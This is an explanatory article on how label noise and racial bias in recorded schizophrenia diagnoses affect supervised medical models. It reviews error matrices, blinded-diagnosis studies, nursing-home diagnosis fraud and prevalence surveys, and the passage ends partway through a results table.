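# Training models on biased expert diagnoses: race, schizophrenia labels and methods of correction

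## The patient's condition, the recorded diagnosis and the errors between them

Developers train many medical prediction models on thousands of patient records, each with a clinician's diagnosis, to predict that diagnosis from the rest of the record. If the clinicians kept making the same mistake, the model learns to repeat it. In a long-studied example from psychiatry, clinicians in the United States and Britain diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white patients. Diagnostic error causes part of that gap, though how much is disputed. Anyone who wants to train a model on such diagnoses, or correct one already trained, has to specify what the diagnoses were supposed to record and how they differ from it.

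The usual technique is supervised learning. The developer supplies examples, each made up of features (age, symptoms, words in the clinical notes, past prescriptions) and a label, which is the answer the model should give. The training program starts with a poor rule and repeatedly adjusts its numerical settings to bring its answers closer to the labels. The finished model then predicts labels for new patients. This procedure never checks the labels against the patients' actual conditions. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, point out that training treats the labels as "ground truth", although a clinical diagnosis reflects the subjective decision of a single care provider.

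The target is what the model is meant to predict, here the patient's actual condition. The recorded label is the clinician's diagnosis in the training data. Label noise is any disagreement between the two, whatever its pattern. A model that matches 95% of recorded labels predicts clinicians' diagnoses very well, but it might not predict illness equally well.

### How psychiatrists tell schizophrenia from affective disorder

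Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions (fixed false beliefs) and hallucinations (such as hearing voices). It occurs in several disorders, which American psychiatrists define by the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), while much of the world uses the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). According to Empendium's *Key elements of the DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for common psychotic disorders*, the current DSM requires at least two of five symptoms for schizophrenia: delusions, hallucinations, disorganized speech, disorganized or catatonic behavior, and "negative" symptoms such as flattened emotion. At least one must be among the first three. The acute phase must last at least a month, unless treatment shortens it, and the whole illness must last at least six months.

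Affective disorders are disorders of mood, such as major depression and bipolar disorder, which involves periods of mania. Severe episodes can also include delusions and hallucinations. Schizoaffective disorder is diagnosed in patients who have both the symptoms of schizophrenia and major mood episodes in one continuous illness.

A patient who arrives at a hospital hearing voices, sleepless and talking very fast could have schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or a mood disorder with psychotic features. The diagnosis depends on the timing of the psychotic and mood symptoms. According to StatPearls' *Schizoaffective Disorder* (2023), patients with psychotic depression or psychotic bipolar disorder have delusions and hallucinations only during mood episodes. If a patient has ever had them for two weeks or more without a major mood episode, the diagnosis is schizoaffective disorder or schizophrenia.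 To be diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder rather than schizophrenia, the patient must have had mood episodes for more than half of the total illness, according to MSD Manuals' *Schizoaffective Disorder*. *Empirical Support for DSM-IV Schizoaffective Disorder* notes that timing also mattered under DSM-IV, when a patient with symptoms of both schizophrenia and mania could receive three different diagnoses depending on when the symptoms occurred relative to each other.

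Clinicians rarely see the timing of symptoms for themselves. They reconstruct it from the patient's memory, from relatives and from old notes, often while the patient is acutely ill. StatPearls warns clinicians not to "fill in the blanks" with preconceived notions about the history, and expectations about a group of patients could enter a diagnosis at this point. Blood tests and brain scans are optional and help to exclude other causes, such as drugs or an infection. Cross and colleagues give the example of a clear error in which a patient is diagnosed with hypertension despite normal blood pressure readings, but psychiatry has no comparable measurement for checking a diagnosis.

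Clinicians often disagree on psychiatric diagnoses. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and agreement did not differ significantly with experience. Senior psychiatrists had set a reference diagnosis for each case by consensus. The doctors matched it 94% of the time on the bipolar case, but 37%, 43% and 54% of the time on the three schizophrenia cases.

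Results from live interviews are less consistent. Researchers usually measure agreement between clinicians with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* reports a kappa for schizophrenia of 0.46 in the DSM-5 field trials and 0.87 in the ICD-11 field trials, and attributes the difference mainly to study design. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed the same patient at different times, without the fixed questions and scoring rules of a structured interview. This is closer to how diagnoses get into hospital records.

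### Four patterns of label noise

The pattern of errors affects a model more than their number does. Research on noisy labels distinguishes several patterns by what makes an error more or less likely.

| Pattern | The chance of a wrong label depends on | Psychiatric example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | A data-entry fault swaps the codes for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in 2% of records, at random. |
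| Class-dependent | the true condition | Clinicians miss schizophrenia more often than they miss bipolar disorder, to the same degree in all patients. |
| Group-dependent | the true condition and the patient's group | Among patients with psychotic bipolar disorder, clinicians record schizophrenia more often if the patient is Black. |
| Instance-dependent | the features of the individual case | Clinicians overlook schizophrenia when the patient also has striking obsessions. |

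The names for these types of noise vary. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, note that some fairness researchers call group-dependent noise instance-dependent because group membership is one feature of a case. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses an older scheme that describes class-dependent noise as "at random", although it follows a definite pattern. From here on, label bias means label noise whose rate or direction differs systematically between groups of patients. Group-dependent noise is always label bias under this definition, and instance-dependent noise is label bias whenever the features that mislead clinicians are more common in one group.

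Much of the mathematics assumes the class-dependent pattern. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this assumption standard and adds that it has worked in practice even where errors may vary from case to case. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) objects that the chance of an error often depends on the case. The survey by Boberg and colleagues supports this objection for psychiatric diagnosis. All three of its schizophrenia cases had the same reference diagnosis, but doctors made different errors on each: 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder for the first, 45% a personality disorder for the second and 25% bipolar disorder for the third. The researchers suggest that doctors anchored on a salient feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic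 symptoms. These errors were missed diagnoses of schizophrenia, and the study did not compare patients of different races, so it is relevant to the racial gap only in showing that diagnostic errors follow patterns.

### The error matrix

An error matrix (also called a transition or confusion matrix) lists the probability of each recorded label given each true condition. With two conditions, it needs only two numbers. The false-positive label rate, *a*, is the share of patients without the condition who are recorded as having it. The false-negative label rate, *b*, is the share of patients with the condition who are recorded as not having it.

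In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with psychosis, 40 have schizophrenia and 60 have an affective disorder with psychotic features. Clinicians wrongly record schizophrenia for 12 of the 60, so the false positive rate is *a* = 12/60 = 0.20. They miss schizophrenia in 4 of the 40, so the false negative rate is *b* = 4/40 = 0.10.

| True condition | Recorded: schizophrenia | Recorded: affective disorder | Total |
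|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 36 (1 − *b* = 0.90) | 4 (*b* = 0.10) | 40 |
| Affective disorder | 12 (*a* = 0.20) | 48 (1 − *a* = 0.80) | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The records show 48 cases of schizophrenia where there are 40. In general, if π is the true share of patients with the condition, the recorded share is

π(1 − *b*) + (1 − π)*a*,

which here gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48. Note that *a* is not the chance that a given schizophrenia diagnosis is wrong. That chance is 12 out of 48, or 25%, and it would change if the mix of patients changed, even with clinicians who erred at the same rates. A researcher who has only the records sees the bottom row of the table and nothing above it.

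The matrix grows with the number of diagnoses, and group-dependent noise requires a separate matrix for each group. Under instance-dependent noise, *a* and *b* vary from case to case, so a single matrix can only give averages. Most theory requires that *a* + *b* be less than 1. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains this as requiring the recorded label to still carry information about the true one. If *a* + *b* were 1, clinicians would write "schizophrenia" at the same rate for patients with and without it. For the invented clinicians the sum is 0.30, well below 1. Several methods for correcting labels begin by estimating the matrix.

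### Why more data removes some errors and preserves others

Suppose a data-entry fault flips 10% of labels at random. Among patients whose symptoms imply a 70% chance of schizophrenia, the share recorded as having it will be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. Among patients with a 30% chance, it will be 34%. The flips pull each figure towards 50% but never past it, so the more likely diagnosis in the records is also more likely in fact. Chance can hide this pattern in a small dataset, but in a large one the flip rate in each direction will be close to 10%, and a model can learn the right dividing line between diagnoses, though the probabilities it reports will be somewhat too close to 50%.

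At the rates in the table, *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.10, patients with a 45% chance of schizophrenia are recorded as having it 51.5% of the time (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2). Most of them are therefore recorded as having schizophrenia, although affective disorder is the better diagnosis. More data would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error. Across all patients, the true share of schizophrenia is 40%, but the recorded share might be 43% or 53% by chance in a sample of 100, and will lie within about a tenth of a point of 48% in a sample of a million.

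In the survey by Boberg and colleagues, doctors gave about 210 diagnoses for each case, enough for individual slips to average out. Yet for two of the three schizophrenia cases, the most common diagnosis was not schizophrenia, so a model trained to match the most common diagnosis would have learned to get both wrong.

Image analysis offers some evidence that random and systematic errors affect models differently. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, cite earlier work on models that outline structures in images. Random labeling errors did little harm to these models, but systematic ones harmed them even at modest levels. Outlining is a different task from diagnosis, but the arithmetic above suggests the same would be true of models trained on diagnoses.

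### A correct record of the wrong quantity

A label can be recorded accurately and still be a misleading measure of illness. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that allocated places in a care-management program to high-risk patients. Its developers had trained it to predict future health care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But patients with less access to care generate lower costs at the same level of illness, and the model's choices showed racial disparities as a result. Even with accurate cost records, the developers needed to predict a different outcome, and the paper suggests the number of chronic diseases.

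Psychiatric records contain both problems, which are easy to confuse. Hospitals enter diagnosis codes for billing, as Chen and colleagues also note, and have financial incentives to over-report some conditions and under-report others. A code can therefore accurately record what the hospital billed but be an unreliable record of what the clinician thought, and an even less reliable one of what the patient had. Whether the code counts as an error depends on what the model is meant to predict. If a hospital wants to forecast how many schizophrenia diagnoses its staff will write next year, the recorded diagnosis is the target, so there is no label noise.

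### When experts dispute the category

All of this assumes that each patient has a true condition that the recorded diagnosis can get wrong, which is partly in dispute for these disorders. *Boundaries of schizoaffective disorder* (Kotov and colleagues, 2013) followed patients after a first hospital admission for psychosis in Suffolk County, New York, tracking the symptoms of 526 over four years and the outcomes of 413 after ten. Patients who had been psychotic outside a mood episode for ten days or more scored 11 points lower on a standard scale of functioning. This sharp drop supports a real boundary between affective psychosis and schizophrenia, close to the manual's two-week threshold. The researchers found no boundary between schizoaffective disorder and schizophrenia. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study by Roman Kotov, PhD and Colleagues Calls into Question the Diagnosis*, Kenneth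 Kendler, who had worked on the mood-disorder section of DSM-5, accepted that the data ruled out a smooth continuum but called the case against schizoaffective disorder "not proven". If Kotov and colleagues are right, a clinician who writes "schizoaffective" for a patient with schizophrenia has used another name for the same illness, and counting this as a mistake in an error matrix overstates the clinician's errors.

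The manuals also differ on duration. ICD-11 requires one month of symptoms, according to *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, while the DSM requires six months of illness, so a patient who has been ill for three months can have schizophrenia under ICD-11 but not under the DSM. Diagnoses also change over time. *Diagnostic change 10 years after a first episode of psychosis* followed a British cohort and found that only 59.6% of patients kept their original ICD-10 diagnosis and 55.3% their original DSM diagnosis. Some of those changes corrected an early mistake and others reflected a change in the illness, but the two kinds cannot be separated in these figures.

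The American Psychiatric Association is revising its diagnostic categories, and its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes adding biological markers and features shared across diagnoses. *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026), a critique in Psychiatric Times, argues that these plans leave open whether the diagnoses correspond to real diseases.

In practice, then, "true condition" can only mean the result of the best procedure available, such as one that combines a structured interview, old records, several years of follow-up and agreement among experts. Boberg and colleagues describe their reference diagnoses as points of comparison "rather than a definitive ground truth". The rates *a* and *b* measure how often ordinary diagnoses differ from the result of such a procedure, so they don't include any error that the procedure shares with ordinary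 clinicians.

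## What studies of race and schizophrenia diagnosis have found

Most studies of race and schizophrenia only count the diagnoses that clinicians recorded. These counts show how much diagnosis rates differ between Black and white patients, but not which diagnoses are wrong. To estimate how often clinicians are wrong, researchers need a more accurate diagnosis of the same patients for comparison, which few studies have.

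### The size of the gap

Researchers usually express the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a diagnosis are the share of patients who receive it divided by the share who don't. If 20% of white patients in a hospital receive a diagnosis of schizophrenia, their odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means that Black patients have twice those odds, 0.50, so 33% of them receive the diagnosis, not 40%. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of percentages only when the diagnosis is rare. If 1% of white people have the diagnosis, an odds ratio of 2 means that just under 2% of Black people have it.

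Two meta-analyses pool the American studies. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 41 studies with unstructured assessments and 14 with structured ones. *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 estimates from a search of the literature up to December 2022. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a percentage for a hospital where 20% of white patients receive the diagnosis.

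| Studies pooled | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Share of Black patients with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 meta-analysis, all studies | 2.42 (1.59–3.66) | 38% |
| 2018 meta-analysis, unstructured assessments | 2.43 (1.59–3.72) | 38% |
| 2018 meta-analysis, structured assessments | 1.77 (1.31–2.38) | 31% |
| 2024 meta-analysis | 2.07 (1.64–2.61) | 34% |

The smaller figure for structured assessments might mean that fixed questions help, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Olbert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of study, though they thought a small effect possible. The comparison is also imprecise because, as *The weaponization of medicine* points out, the structured group included semi-structured interviews and symptom checklists, and it is unknown whether the interviewers were culturally competent.

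The results also vary widely between studies. Among those that van der Ven and colleagues pooled, one found odds about five times as high for Black patients as for white patients, while another found slightly lower odds. The researchers attribute about 98% of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They also found a substantial risk of bias in most of the studies. A developer therefore can't assume that the gap in one hospital's records is close to the average of 2.07.

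Clinicians began to associate schizophrenia with Black patients fairly recently. *Dance/movement therapy as a holistic approach to diminish health discrepancies* reports that they largely associated the diagnosis with middle-class white housewives before the civil rights era, and that the association shifted towards Black men from the mid-1950s. The psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl traced the change through the records of a state mental institution in Ionia, Michigan. Kennedy (2022) summarizes his account in *Pathologizing Bias*. In the 1930s and 1940s, the staff did not see patients with schizophrenia as unusually violent. The second edition of the DSM, from the 1960s, emphasized hostile forms of the illness, advertisements for antipsychotic drugs used African art, and two New York psychiatrists proposed a "protest psychosis" that they blamed on Black liberation movements. Some psychiatrists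 objected to their profession's conduct at the time. *Dimensions of Institutional Racism in Psychiatry*, a paper read at the American Psychiatric Association's 1970 meeting, urged white psychiatrists to change racist practices in their own institutions. Metzl's history helps explain how clinicians might have come to expect schizophrenia in Black men, but it doesn't measure how many diagnoses were wrong.

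The pooled odds ratios do not separate misdiagnosis from a real difference in how common schizophrenia is. Suppose that 20% of Black patients and 20% of white patients have schizophrenia, and that clinicians miss a tenth of cases in each group. If clinicians wrongly record it in 2.5% of the white patients without schizophrenia and 20% of the Black patients without it, the records will show it in 20% of white patients and 34% of Black patients. The records would look the same if the rate of wrong diagnoses were 2.5% in both groups and 36% of the Black patients really had schizophrenia. Van der Ven and colleagues argue that diagnostic bias alone does not account for the gap. To measure how much of the gap bias explains, researchers have to compare Black and white patients who have the same condition.

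### Three diagnoses for each patient

Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, diagnosed each patient three times, once without any sign of the patient's race. They recruited 195 African American and white patients at the University of Cincinnati Hospital between January 1998 and May 2001. All were aged 18 to 45 and had at least one psychotic symptom. The researchers excluded anyone whose symptoms seemed to come from drugs, alcohol or a medical illness.

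The first diagnosis was the one the patient's hospital psychiatrist wrote in the discharge summary. For the second, trained psychologists or a social worker used the SCID, a structured interview that follows the DSM criteria. They taped each interview and added a spoken description of the patient's behavior.

The third was a blinded consensus diagnosis, made by experts who worked from records without signs of race. Two investigators, one African American and one white, deleted every reference to ethnicity from the interview transcript and reworded the patient's speech into neutral English, using a Midwestern newscaster as their model. The team also removed names, addresses and ethnic references from copies of the medical records. Two psychiatrists separately completed the SCID from the edited material, then agreed on a diagnosis. The researchers drew each pair at random from a panel of one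 Black man, one Black woman, one white man and one white woman. To check the blinding, they asked the psychiatrists to guess each patient's ethnicity. The psychiatrists correctly identified African American patients between 46% and 52% of the time, no better than chance.

The psychiatrists diagnosed 79 of the 195 patients with an affective disorder, usually bipolar disorder. The next table shows how many of those 79 were diagnosed with a schizophrenia-spectrum or schizoaffective disorder by the people who knew their race.

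| Patients with an affective disorder by blinded consensus | Number | Clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia-spectrum or schizoaffective disorder | Same diagnosis from structured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American men | 17 | 8 (47%) | 8 (47%) |
| African American women | 22 | 2 (9%) | 3 (14%) |
| White men | 25 | 4 (16%) | 3 (12%) |
| White women | 15 | 3 (20%) | 2 (13%) |

If the consensus diagnoses are right, these percentages estimate *a*, the false-positive label rate. For clinical diagnoses, *a* is 0.47 among African American men and 0.15 (9 of 62) among the other patients. The rate for African American women was no higher than for white patients, so a single error rate for all Black patients would be too low for the men and too high for the women. The study reports only on patients whom the experts placed in the affective group, so it cannot be used to estimate *b*, the share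 of patients with schizophrenia whose clinicians missed it.

Strakowski and colleagues defined an error broadly. Half of the eight clinical diagnoses in African American men were schizoaffective disorder, a category whose boundaries psychiatrists dispute. The researchers counted it because they feared the label would make it easier to change a diagnosis of affective disorder to schizophrenia over time, a change that earlier research suggested was more likely for African American patients. Without schizoaffective disorder, the clinical figures are 4 of 17 African American men and 3 of the other 62 patients. Even then, "schizophrenia-spectrum" covers several diagnoses besides schizophrenia, including unspecified psychosis.

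Seventeen men are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 26% to 69% for 8 of 17 and from about 8% to 25% for 9 of 62. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, parents' employment and history of drug use, but every patient came from the same hospital.

The gap in the structured interviews is harder to explain as carelessness, because the interviewers had to ask about every symptom. Neighbors, in *The (Mis)Diagnosis of Mental Disorder in African Americans*, reviewed early studies in which researchers using structured methods often disagreed with the hospital's diagnosis of Black patients. Neighbors considered them the best evidence of misdiagnosis then available, assuming that structured methods leave less room for stereotypes. The gap in the Cincinnati interviews weakens that assumption.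 The interviewers could see the patients and knew the clinicians' working diagnosis, so they may have shared some of the clinicians' errors. A developer who replaced the clinical labels with the interviewers' labels would have kept nearly the whole gap.

The blinded experts never met the patients, so they may have wrongly missed signs of schizophrenia that the transcripts left out. Strakowski and colleagues reply that the experts had much of the same information as everyone else, including a description of the patient's behavior, and that symptom ratings differed little between the groups. They add that the clinicians and the interviewers did not diagnose schizophrenia in the same African American men. If both had seen real signs that the transcripts lacked, they should have picked out the same patients.

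That last argument has some merit, but the two sets of men did overlap, with agreement of 57%. The experts could also have made ordinary mistakes. If schizophrenia was more common among the African American men in the hospital, then a larger share of the African American men in the "affective" group would be patients with schizophrenia whom the experts had misjudged. Some of the apparent false positives would then be correct diagnoses. The experts also had to judge patients without ethnic information. The researchers warn against removing it in everyday practice, because clinicians need to know a patient's cultural background to interpret symptoms accurately.

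### How the errors might arise

Strakowski and colleagues expected to find that "first-rank" symptoms were misleading the clinicians. These are certain hallucinations and delusions, such as hearing voices comment on what one is doing or believing that an outside force controls one's actions. The German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider regarded them as signs of schizophrenia, but they are also common in other psychotic disorders. The structured interviewers recorded first-rank symptoms in 76% of the African American men and 36% of the white men, but the blinded experts found no significant difference between the groups. Adjusting for these symptoms hardly changed the gap in diagnoses.

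The researchers then searched their data for other explanations and found one in the timing of symptoms, which the DSM uses to separate schizophrenia from affective disorder. The SCID requires the interviewer to decide whether the patient has ever been psychotic without significant mood symptoms. Interviewers decided that 47% of the African American men had been, while experts reading transcripts of the same interviews decided that 15% had. Interviewers also recorded periods of recovery in 24% of these men, while the experts recorded them in 59%. Scores for mania, depression and psychosis did not distinguish the men whom interviewers diagnosed with schizophrenia from the rest. If this explanation is right, the interviewers noted the mood symptoms but thought the psychosis outlasted them. The team had not planned these comparisons and called the findings preliminary.

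Clinicians can also go wrong earlier, by not recording mood symptoms. An earlier study by the same group at the same hospital compared routine diagnoses with structured-interview diagnoses in patients with a first episode of psychosis. Among 99 patients who came through the psychiatric emergency service, the two diagnoses disagreed in 57. In 33 of these, the emergency record lacked information that the research interview contained, usually about mood. In the other 24, both records described similar symptoms but the emergency staff had applied the criteria differently. Missing information affected 40% of non-white patients and 22% of white patients, while misapplied criteria affected 24% of each group.

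These figures suggest that race influenced what the staff asked, heard or wrote down more than how they reasoned from it. They do not directly explain an excess of schizophrenia diagnoses, because this sample had none. The emergency staff diagnosed schizophrenia in 16% of white patients and 16% of non-white patients, although they diagnosed unspecified psychosis in 16% of white patients and 32% of non-white patients. The researchers suspected that their own earlier publications had made local staff more cautious about diagnosing schizophrenia. The missing information still matters to anyone who trains a model on hospital notes, because if the staff never wrote down a patient's mood symptoms, a second reader of the notes could not correct the resulting error in the diagnosis.

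Gara, Vega and colleagues, including several of the Cincinnati researchers, used blinded diagnoses in a larger sample in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment* (2012). They studied 610 inpatients and outpatients at six US academic medical centers: 241 African American, 220 non-Latino white and 149 Latino. The odds of an ordinary clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia were 2.7 times as high for African American patients as for white patients (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1), after adjusting for age, sex, income, education, site and whether blinded experts had diagnosed a serious affective disorder. With a broader definition of schizophrenia, the ratio was 2.5. Psychiatric News Alert's *Race Affects Diagnosis of Schizophrenia* (2012) credits the 2.7 figure to researchers who did not know the patients' race, but the figure describes diagnoses made by clinicians who knew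 it.

This study addresses the criticism that the earlier result came from one hospital and 17 men, but the cause of the gap is less clear. African American and white patients had manic and depressive symptoms of similar overall severity, but the African American patients had more severe psychosis. Clinicians may have focused on the psychosis and given too little weight to mood symptoms that were as severe as those of white patients. Alternatively, some of the patients with more severe psychosis may have had schizophrenia, and adjusting for the presence of an affective disorder would not fully remove that difference between the groups.

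A later study by the same lead author examined patients who already had a schizophrenia diagnosis. According to Kennedy, Black patients were more likely than white patients to screen positive for major depression. This is consistent with clinicians overlooking mood disorders in Black patients, but a positive screening test is not a diagnosis, and people with schizophrenia can also be depressed.

Trust between the patient and the interviewer may also matter. Eack and colleagues (2012), in *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty as a Mediator of Racial Disparities*, reanalyzed data on 215 African American and 537 white inpatients from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study of 1995. Researchers interviewed the patients with structured measures and recorded whether each one seemed honest. They diagnosed schizophrenia in 45% of the African American patients and 19% of the white patients. Eack and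 colleagues describe the African American patients as "more than three times as likely" to receive the diagnosis, which is true of the odds (the ratio is about 3.5), but the percentage is 2.4 times as high.

Eack and colleagues tested possible mediators, meaning steps through which race might affect the diagnosis. Social circumstances and symptoms explained a modest part of the racial gap. The patient's honesty, as perceived by the interviewer, was the only consistent mediator, and adjusting for it reduced the gap substantially. A later summary of the work, *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty Mediates Racial Disparities in the Diagnosis of Schizophrenia* (Bahorik, Newhill and colleagues, 2014), reports that patients whom the interviewer thought dishonest were nearly 1.5 times as likely as others to be diagnosed with schizophrenia.

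An effect of that size cannot account for the whole gap. Even if the interviewers had judged every African American patient dishonest and every white patient honest, multiplying the white rate of 19% by 1.5 would give about 28%, far below the African American rate of 45%. The direction of cause is also uncertain. An interviewer who distrusts a patient may assume the patient is hiding symptoms and diagnose schizophrenia. But schizophrenia may also make a patient suspicious or guarded, and so appear dishonest. These explanations are hard to separate because the interviewers both judged honesty and made the diagnosis.

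### Experiments with written cases

In studies of real patients, racial groups also differ in income, treatment history and perhaps illness. An experiment can remove these differences by giving clinicians the same written case, known as a vignette, and changing only the patient's described race. Any difference in the diagnoses must then come from the clinicians.

Neighbors describes two such experiments with conflicting results. In 1988, Loring and Powell asked 290 psychiatrists to diagnose a case written as a clear example of schizophrenia with dependent personality disorder. They varied the patient's race and sex and left out both for some psychiatrists, who were correct most often. Both Black and white psychiatrists gave Black patients more severe diagnoses and diagnosed them with paranoid schizophrenia more often.

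In 1992, the British psychiatrist Roland Littlewood gave 342 health professionals a case designed to fit six common diagnoses equally well. One version described the patient as "born locally" and the other as born locally to Jamaican parents. The change made no difference to the diagnosis. Such an ambiguous case should have left more room for stereotypes than Loring and Powell's clear one, so the null result counts against the claim that clinicians diagnose schizophrenia whenever they learn that a patient is Black. But the mention of Jamaican parents may have been too slight a cue, and the two experiments differed in the case, the participants and the period.

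Neither experiment reproduces the error that the Cincinnati studies examined. Loring and Powell's patient had schizophrenia, so their psychiatrists could choose the wrong type of schizophrenia but could not mistake an affective disorder for it. A vignette also supplies every symptom in writing. If race mainly affects which symptoms patients disclose and clinicians record, as the emergency-service data suggest, a vignette experiment would miss most of the effect. Hospital records could therefore be biased despite the null result, and Loring and Powell's positive result does not show how often clinicians make such errors with real patients.

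Before the blinded studies appeared, Neighbors concluded that the evidence on misdiagnosis was neither clear nor definitive. The blinded studies strengthened the case that clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in some African American patients with affective disorders. They also suggest that the clinician's race offers limited protection against overdiagnosis. Loring and Powell found the same tendency in Black and white psychiatrists, and the Cincinnati wards had ethnically diverse staff.

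### Schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes

All of these studies treat a wrong diagnosis as an error of judgment, but some staff in American nursing homes have recorded schizophrenia knowing that the resident did not have it. *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains the incentive. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, gives each one a star rating. The rating depends partly on the percentage of residents who take antipsychotic drugs, because homes have used these drugs to sedate people with dementia, in whom they increase the risk of death. CMS leaves residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis out of the count, so a home can improve its rating by adding the diagnosis to the records of residents who take the drugs.

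The inspector general reviewed inspections of 40 homes, conducted between 2018 and 2021 according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers. In one home, the reported share of residents on antipsychotics fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses. At another, a nurse told inspectors that staff added the diagnoses "to help our quality measures". Some homes had set their electronic records to alert nurses when a resident took an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis. One medical director diagnosed schizophrenia in a 77-year-old without seeing the resident, citing the prescription as the reason. Schizophrenia usually begins in the teens or early adulthood and rarely appears so late in life.

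Several homes also added schizophrenia to assessments they had already sent to CMS. They used a procedure meant for correcting errors and said they were fixing data-entry mistakes, but inspectors found that they were replacing accurate information with inaccurate information. A developer who kept only the latest version of each record, which is normally sensible, would have kept the false diagnosis.

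The inspector general chose the 40 inspections because they dealt with schizophrenia diagnoses and antipsychotic use, so they cannot show how common the practice is nationally. Wider data suggest it went beyond a few homes. An earlier HHS OIG report found that nearly a third of the residents reported as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for treatment of it. ECRI's *OIG* (2022), a news summary from a patient-safety organization, reports that unsupported schizophrenia diagnoses rose 194% between 2015 and 2019. A missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis is false, since a resident may have had the illness for decades without recent treatment under that code. HHS OIG lists all three of its 2026 recommendations to CMS as not yet implemented, including one to use data more to find suspicious diagnoses.

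In these records, the chance of a false label depends on whether the resident takes an antipsychotic, which makes the errors instance-dependent. They would also be label bias if they were more common among Black residents. The inspector general's 2026 findings do not compare residents by race, but Kennedy cites news reporting that Black nursing-home residents with dementia were 1.7 times as likely as white ones to have a schizophrenia diagnosis. Homes might have given Black residents more antipsychotics and then added the diagnosis to match, or doctors might have been more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black residents regardless of the drugs they took. Some residents may also have had the diagnosis since youth, correctly or not.

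## How much of the racial gap is diagnostic error

The blinded studies suggest that clinicians wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in some Black patients, but these errors might explain most of the gap in recorded diagnoses or only a little of it. The argument that they explain most of it has three premises: that schizophrenia is equally common in Black and white people, that clinicians interpret the same symptoms differently depending on the patient's race, and that they do so often enough to produce the whole excess.

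The second premise has the strongest support, because the blinded experts in Cincinnati disagreed with ordinary diagnoses most often when the patient was a Black man. *The weaponization of medicine* suggests a possible mechanism, in which a white clinician with less empathy for a Black patient mistakes sadness for anger, or fear for paranoia. It cites experiments, some using brain imaging, in which people reacted less strongly to the pain of someone of another race, but these experiments did not test diagnosis.

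The first premise is harder to defend. The same paper attributes overdiagnosis largely to clinicians' racial biases, but it also argues that racism exposes Black people to more traumatic stress, which can contribute to psychosis. If so, the true rates are unlikely to be equal. The paper considers a genetic difference unlikely, but people with the same genetic risk can fall ill at different rates if they live in different conditions. *From Womb to Neighborhood*, a review of American research on the social causes of psychosis, reports that Black women in the United States have higher risks of infection during pregnancy and of poor fetal growth, both of which researchers have linked to later psychotic disorders in the child. The review adds that none of the studies behind those links adequately accounted for racial differences in birth complications. The studies make a real racial difference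 in illness plausible, but they don't measure it.

### A national survey of American households

To test the first premise, researchers have to assess people whether or not they have ever seen a psychiatrist. *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) used a national sample of 4,764 adults living in US households. Clinicians interviewed them with the SCID, the structured interview also used in Cincinnati. They looked for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and schizophreniform disorder (an illness similar to schizophrenia that lasts less than six months), which the survey grouped as schizophrenia spectrum disorders.

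The clinicians diagnosed one of these disorders in 4.1% of Black participants and 1.2% of white participants. They found psychotic symptoms, with or without a disorder, in 9.3% of Black participants and 4.9% of white participants. The researchers then adjusted for an index of social disadvantage in each participant's neighborhood. The table gives the odds ratios relative to white participants, with 95% confidence intervals.

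| Group and outcome | Adjusted for age and sex | Also adjusted for neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants, schizophrenia spectrum disorder | 3.49 (1.37–8.91) | 2.49 (0.63–9.90) |
| Black participants, psychotic symptoms | 2.04 (1.15–3.63) | 1.69 (0.83–3.44) |
| Multiracial participants, schizophrenia spectrum disorder | 4.59 (1.53–13.76) | 3.95 (1.30–12.00) |

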